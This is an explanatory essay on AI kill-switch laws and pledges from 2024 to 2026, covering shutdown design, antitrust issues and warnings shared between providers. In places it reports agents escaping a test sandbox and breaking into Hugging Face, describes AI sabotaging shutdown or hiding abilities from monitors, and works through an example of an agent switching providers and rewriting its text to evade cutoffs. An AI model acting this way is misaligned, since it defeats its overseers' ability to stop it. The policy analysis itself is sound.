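Europe has had a case similar to the smog case, and this time the companies admitted what they had done. Daimler, BMW and Volkswagen held technical meetings about systems that clean diesel exhaust by injecting a liquid called AdBlue. Between 2009 and 2014 they reached an understanding on the size of the AdBlue tanks and how far a car should travel between refills. They had the technology to clean the exhaust better than the law required, but each knew that the others would not compete on this. In 2021 the European Commission fined BMW and Volkswagen a total of €875 million. Daimler was not fined because it had revealed the cartel.

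The Commission told the carmakers that some of their cooperation was allowed, including standardising the neck of the AdBlue tank, discussing the quality of the liquid and jointly developing software to control the dose. AI developers could similarly share the program that stops an agent, but an understanding that none of them would build a faster one could lead to a large fine.

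## Kill-switch bills and shutdown pledges, 2024 to 2026

Lawmakers can require a developer to have a kill switch, to build it to a common design, to share it with competitors, or to obey someone else's order to use it. Since 2024, most proposals have dealt with having a switch and obeying orders. None of the kill-switch bills before Congress in 2026 appears to require sharing.

### Early attempts in Seoul and California

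At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 AI companies, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and China's Zhipu (now Z.ai), promised to decide what level of risk would be intolerable and not to develop or deploy a model they could not keep below it. A company could keep this promise without being able to stop a running model quickly, though some news reports called it a kill switch. Each company set its own limit and judged for itself whether a model had reached it. The companies also agreed to "work toward information sharing", which did not commit them to share any tool.

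California's legislature passed a much more demanding bill, SB 1047, later that year. Before spending more than $100 million on computing power to train a model, a developer would have needed a way to promptly stop the training and every copy of the model under its control. It would have had to report safety incidents to the state's attorney general within 72 hours. Operators of large data centres would also have needed a way to cut off customers using enough computing power to train such a model, so a shutdown would not have depended on the developer alone.

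Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. He objected that it covered only the largest and most expensive models, whether or not people used them for anything risky, and could give the public false confidence about smaller ones. In 2025 he signed a law that requires large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents but does not require a kill switch.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

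The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) revived the idea at the federal level. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced it in the US House of Representatives on 23 July, two days after OpenAI publicly disclosed the Hugging Face break-in.

The bill covers AI systems that took more than $100 million of computing power to develop, at US cloud prices. It applies only if the company also offers the system to others, for example as an online service, and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. Bhargava, a partner at the law firm Reed Smith, says in TechTarget's *AI Kill Switch Act raises questions for CIOs* that few companies will reach that figure.

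The revenue test could also leave out the newest models. If regulators treated each model as a separate system, one launched in January 2027 would have no revenue for 2026, so the law would not cover it until 2028. Developers often replace models within a year. The Department of Homeland Security could close this gap, because the bill requires it to update the definitions every year.

A covered company would have to be able to stop a model from answering requests, cut off users' access to it, suspend particular accounts or patterns of use, and shut it down completely. The department would also have to consider requiring milder measures, such as slowing the model, disabling one of its abilities or moving customers to an earlier version. It would have 180 days after the bill became law to publish voluntary standards for shutdowns, three months longer than it would have for the compulsory rules.

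The bill sets no maximum time for a shutdown and requires no regular tests. A company that received an order would have to carry it out "as soon as practicable", and officials would then check whether it had done so. OpenAI took nine days to permanently stop its research models in July 2026, and it could have argued that this met the standard.

Homeland Security could issue an order after a "covered incident", which means any of the following:

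- someone or something sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut the system down
- the system does something unintended that kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage
- the system hides an ability, intention or action from a monitor or shutdown mechanism
- people lose control of the system, for example because it pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend

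The press release *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), from Ted Lieu's office, describes the power as covering systems that can cause catastrophic harm. Under the bill, however, the department could use it only after determining that an incident had happened. A separate bill, the FRONTIER Act, would let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a company's AI development when it presents an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). The government could then act before any harm occurred.

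The Kill Switch Act might not have applied to the incident that prompted it. It excludes anything that happens during structured testing, including red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a system misbehave. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the Hugging Face attack began inside a test, with a model that OpenAI had not released. The government could argue that the test ended when the agents left the sandbox, since the bill defines red-teaming as work in a controlled environment. The bill would settle the question if it excluded only incidents that stay inside the test environment.

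The deadline for reporting incidents is also long, as a company would have 15 days after learning of one. OpenAI's staff found on 5 July that agents had taken control of an internal service, so a report would have been due on 20 July, a week after the attack on Hugging Face ended. Under SB 1047's 72-hour limit, it would have been due on 8 July, three days before the agents got into Hugging Face's live systems. Both dates assume that the takeover would have legally counted as an incident.

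### Orders, appeals and fines

The secretary of homeland security would issue orders after consulting the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence. Each order would have to be proportionate to the incident. Anadolu's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* explains that the company would carry out the order itself, and the department would have no direct access to the company's servers. A hacker who broke into the department therefore could not directly switch off every American model, although a forged order might fool a company.

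A company would have 48 hours to ask the department to reconsider an order, and the department would have five days to answer. If it did not answer, the request would fail. The company would have to obey the order in the meantime, so a mistaken one could keep a model offline for a week before the department had to respond. The company could also go to a federal appeals court.

A company without a working switch could face fines of up to $2 million a day, and one that defied an emergency order could face up to $20 million a day. Even the larger fine may not deter the largest developers. A model that earns more than $7.3 billion a year brings in more than $20 million a day, so paying the fine could be cheaper than shutting the model down, though a shutdown would also save some running costs. For a model that earns $20 billion a year, the lost revenue would be about $55 million a day. The Attorney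 General could sue to enforce the order, and executives would be much less likely to defy a judge.

### The Stop Rogue AI Act and the AI Emergency Button Act

The Stop Rogue AI Act would instead help organisations control the agents on their own networks. Axios' *New bill cracks down on AI agents after Hugging Face breach* (2026) described the bill on 3 September. *Gottheimer Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Stop Rogue AI Agents* (2026), a press release from the office of Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, gives 9 September as the date of introduction. His co-sponsor, Mike Lawler, is a New York Republican.

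The National Institute of Standards and Technology, which writes technical standards for the US government, would have a year to produce standards for agents. An organisation that followed them would keep a list of the agents on its systems, check who built and runs each one, monitor them for behaviour outside their approved limits, and be able to revoke their access at any time. Federal agencies and contractors would have to apply these safeguards when buying and using agents, while the standards would only be guidance for everyone else. Gottheimer's office announced no fines, but a contractor that ignored the standards could presumably lose government work.

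Under this bill, the organisation rather than an official would decide when to cut off an agent, and the cutoff would work whichever company's model the agent was using. Better identification could also have helped Hugging Face, which spent days investigating an attack without knowing that the agents were OpenAI's. But an agent that breaks into a network is unlikely to identify itself honestly, so the organisation would have to block unidentified agents by default.

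The bill's supporters include Palo Alto Networks, GoDaddy and Infoblox, which sell security or internet services and could profit from the new standards. Infoblox praised the bill for promoting open standards that different suppliers can follow, instead of tying agencies to one company's platform. Open standards would avoid the objection that SawStop faced when it asked for a rule while holding the patents.

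Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, proposed a simpler requirement in his AI Emergency Button Act. According to News' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026), he summarized it as requiring anyone who sells an advanced AI model in the United States to have a kill switch. That summary does not define an advanced model or mention tests or penalties. The New York Sun's *This Republican Senator Wants AI Labs To Create Their Own ‘Kill Switch’* reported that each developer would create its own switch. The companies, not the government, would decide when to use the switches.

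On 16 September Kennedy asked the Senate to advance the bill by unanimous consent, a shortcut that any one senator can block. Rand Paul, a Kentucky Republican, blocked it. He asked whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into software that analyses prescriptions, and proposed a bipartisan committee to study the risks first. Kennedy rejected that as another delay. He told Fox News that his Republican colleagues had "no appetite" for AI regulation (*Rand Paul clashes with fellow Republican over AI ‘kill switch’*, 2026).

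The table compares the bills with the earlier measures.

| Measure | Have a switch | Use a common design | Share the switch | Obey an outside order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul pledge | No | No | No | No |
| California's SB 1047 | Yes | No | No | Only from a court |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Yes | No, but voluntary standards | No | Yes, from Homeland Security |
| Stop Rogue AI Act | Federal agencies and contractors must be able to cut off agents | Common standards, not one tool | No | No |
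| AI Emergency Button Act | Yes | No | No | No |

### What happens in January 2027

The AI Kill Switch Act was still in the House Homeland Security Committee on 26 November, according to Broadband Breakfast. Lieu wants Congress to pass it before the session ends. The bill will lapse if it has not become law when the new Congress begins in early January 2027. Lieu could then reintroduce it with more influence, because House Democrats have elected him to their fourth-highest post and will control the House from January.

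He would still need support from the Senate, where Kennedy's simpler bill met resistance, and probably from the president. In September, Donald Trump dismissed AI leaders' calls for a slowdown and called the claim that AI will destroy the world a hoax, WLRN reported.

Congress would also have to decide whether states could set stricter rules. As introduced, the FRONTIER Act would stop states from adding new duties for AI developers on risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. One of its sponsors, Lori Trahan, has since published a summary of a version that would let stricter state laws stand. Lieu also wants federal rules to set a minimum. He is drafting another bill on testing, audits and disclosure that could require the regular tests missing from his Kill Switch Act.

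### Measures outside Congress

Newsom issued an executive order on AI in September 2026. A governor can use such an order to direct state agencies and change what they buy. But creating new duties and fines for private companies generally requires the legislature, so an executive order is a poor substitute for the bill he vetoed.

The British government has so far refused to legislate for AI kill switches. Ministers can already make temporary regulations in a serious emergency under the Civil Contingencies Act 2004, and might be able to use this power to order a shutdown. But the order would achieve little if the developer had never built a reliable switch or ran the model in another country. That is a good reason to require developers to build the switch before an emergency, whether or not a government gives itself the power to use it.

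Anthropic signed the Paris call of November 2026, which includes a commitment to early warnings, but Google, Meta, and the American and Chinese governments did not. An agent that lost access to Claude could move to a Google model, and Google has not promised under the call to warn anyone about it.

### When an agent changes provider

Requiring every developer to have a kill switch would not by itself stop an agent whose harness can use a rival's model instead. The law professor Thinh Nguyen concludes in *AI ‘kill switch’ could shut internet* that only shutting down the whole internet would guarantee success.

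Cutting off an agent's access is a less drastic response that could still stop many agents. Suppose an agent has accounts with five developers, and each needs 10 hours to notice what the agent is doing and 10 minutes to cut it off. If the agent moves to another developer each time it loses access, and each developer has to notice it independently, stopping it takes almost 51 hours. If the first developer warns the other four as soon as it notices, and they spend an hour checking the warning before acting, all five can cut the agent off in a little over 11 hours. Sharing the warning therefore saves almost 40 hours, while sharing a switch that works twice as fast, without the warning, would save less than half an hour.

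ControlAI, a campaign group that wants strict limits on powerful AI, argues for a channel that one developer or a government could use to get another developer's system stopped. The example supports the part of its case about warnings and requests. A developer that received a request would need a way to find the agent, which might use a different name and payment card for each account. The harness usually sends the new model the same goal and record of past work, so the first developer could pass on distinctive pieces of that text. But an agent could rewrite the text to avoid detection, and the record might contain a customer's private data.

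A channel that let one developer shut down another's model would be much harder to justify, because a false alarm, a forged request or a dishonest competitor could cut off millions of customers. Letting a developer have a single account suspended for a few hours would be less dangerous and would still stop an agent that depended on that account. Sending suspension requests through a government agency would reduce the antitrust problem of one competitor telling another which customers to refuse.

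The AI Kill Switch Act comes close to providing such a channel. It would require every covered company to be able to suspend a pattern of use that the secretary of homeland security had identified as risky, so the secretary could describe the same agent to several companies. But the bill would not require companies to suspend a use whenever the secretary identifies a risk. An emergency order could go only to the company "at issue" in an incident, so the government might have to wait for the agent to cause a new incident on each model. Congress could fix this by allowing a short, narrow order to every company whose model the agent might use next.

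Even that would not reach models run by foreign companies or copies on private computers. It would work best against agents that need the most capable American models, and would become less effective as open models improve.

### Performance rules and design rules

A performance rule requires a result, such as shutdown within the ten-minute limit suggested earlier, while a design rule requires everyone to use a particular tool or method. The AI Kill Switch Act is a loose performance rule because it lists what a company must be able to do but sets no method or time limit.

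Developers would have to share a kill switch only under a design rule, which requires a particular design. If the law required one company's switch, its competitors could not legally operate without it. Lawmakers would have to settle in advance what the owner could charge and what updates it must provide, or the rule would draw the same monopoly objection as the table-saw rule. Relying on one switch would also expose every developer to the same failure at once, as in the CrowdStrike outage.

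A performance rule can have the same effect if it is strict enough. Nvidia claims that its watchdog can stop an agent within milliseconds. If a law required that speed and no other product could match it, every developer would have to buy Nvidia's chips. If the limit were ten minutes, a developer could use Nvidia's watchdog, its own software or possibly a technician at each data centre. Regulators could avoid creating a monopoly by first checking that at least two independent designs can meet the limit.

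The AI Kill Switch Act offers developers no public money, so they would pay for their own switches. If five developers each spent $300 million, the cost of a kill switch in the earlier example, they would spend $1.5 billion in total. If they built one together, each would pay $60 million, plus the cost of fitting the switch to its own systems. A performance rule therefore gives developers a reason to share the cost without forcing them to. Alternatively, the government could buy a good design for $300 million and publish it. Taxpayers would then pay for something that mainly helps some very rich companies, but smaller developers would get it too.

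Customers would also face higher prices and lost service. The AI Kill Switch Act provides no compensation for a business that loses access to a model, even if the shutdown order was a mistake. TechTarget reports that some companies already address this by putting kill-switch terms in their contracts with AI suppliers.

### Small developers and open models

The $500 million revenue test would exempt nearly all small developers. A broader law might cover them, and Kennedy's one-sentence summary of his bill has no exception for them. For a small company that runs its model on a few rented machines, the switch itself could be simple and cheap.

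Having someone ready to use the kill switch at any hour would cost more. A week has 168 hours, so covering one post continuously takes about five people working 40 hours each, allowing for holidays. At $200,000 a person, that costs $1 million a year, or 0.2 per cent of revenue for a company that takes in $500 million and 10 per cent for one that takes in $10 million. Small developers could share an on-call service or pay their cloud provider to act for them.

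Open models raise a harder problem because a developer cannot stop a copy that someone else has downloaded. SB 1047 dealt with this by covering only copies under the developer's control. The AI Kill Switch Act would require a company to be able to "shut down" its technology and has no such exception. A company that sold access to a model and also published its weights could stop the service but not the downloaded copies, so it could not comply if regulators counted them. Whether they count would depend on Homeland Security, which under the bill would have to consider how developers release weights when it updates the definitions.

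The law probably wouldn't cover a developer that only publishes weights, since that developer doesn't run the model for others. It could cover a cloud company that hosted the same model, if the company earned enough from it. This division makes sense, because only the host can cut off customers, and the host learns first if a customer's agent is causing trouble. SB 1047's duty on data centres would have gone further by reaching large customers who brought their own copy of a model.

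Neither approach reaches people who run open models on their own computers. A law could reach them only by banning the publication of powerful weights or requiring controls in chips. Either measure would restrict many harmless users without recovering copies that people already have.

### Jack Clark's case and the fear of misuse

Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark told the BBC on 14 September that society would want to know about kill switches and might eventually want to pass rules about them, according to *AI ‘kill switch’ could shut internet*. He has also said the AI industry is pressing the accelerator and has no brakes, Euro.cz reported in Czech in *Spojené státy chtějí „vypínač“ pro nebezpečnou umělou inteligenci*.

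That overstates the problem, because OpenAI did eventually stop its research models. But a developer that regularly tests its switch and stops profitable work whenever an alarm seems serious can lose business to a competitor that does neither. A law would impose the same duty on both. Anthropic would benefit from such a law because it can afford to comply, but Clark could still be right that one is needed.

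The danger of misuse comes mainly from the government's power to give orders. The AI Kill Switch Act defines an incident so broadly that a model hiding a failed calculation from a monitoring program might count as one, even if nobody was harmed. An administration that disliked a developer could probably find such an incident. Any order would still have to be proportionate, and the secretary would have to report it to Congress, but the bill sets no deadline for that report.

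The US government can restrict some models without this bill. In June 2026, the Commerce Department issued export controls that temporarily blocked access to new Anthropic models, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need kill switch under new bipartisan bill* (2026). This weakens the argument that rejecting the bill would keep the government from interfering. A shutdown law with a narrow trigger and quick judicial review might be safer for developers than leaving officials to adapt powers meant for something else. For example, Congress could make each order expire after 48 hours unless a court extended it. An official could then act at once in an emergency but could not keep a favoured company's competitor offline for weeks.

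A shutdown could cause disruption even if officials acted honestly. TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI* (2026) raised the problem of keeping businesses running afterward. Paul's question about doctors points to the same danger. The AI Kill Switch Act would not make doctors build anything, but their prescription software could stop working if it relied on a model that the government ordered offline.

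Moving customers to an earlier version of the model would reduce the harm if that version did not have the same fault. The bill requires Homeland Security only to consider such a measure. A regular drill could show whether a hospital's software worked with the older version, and would also test the kill switch.
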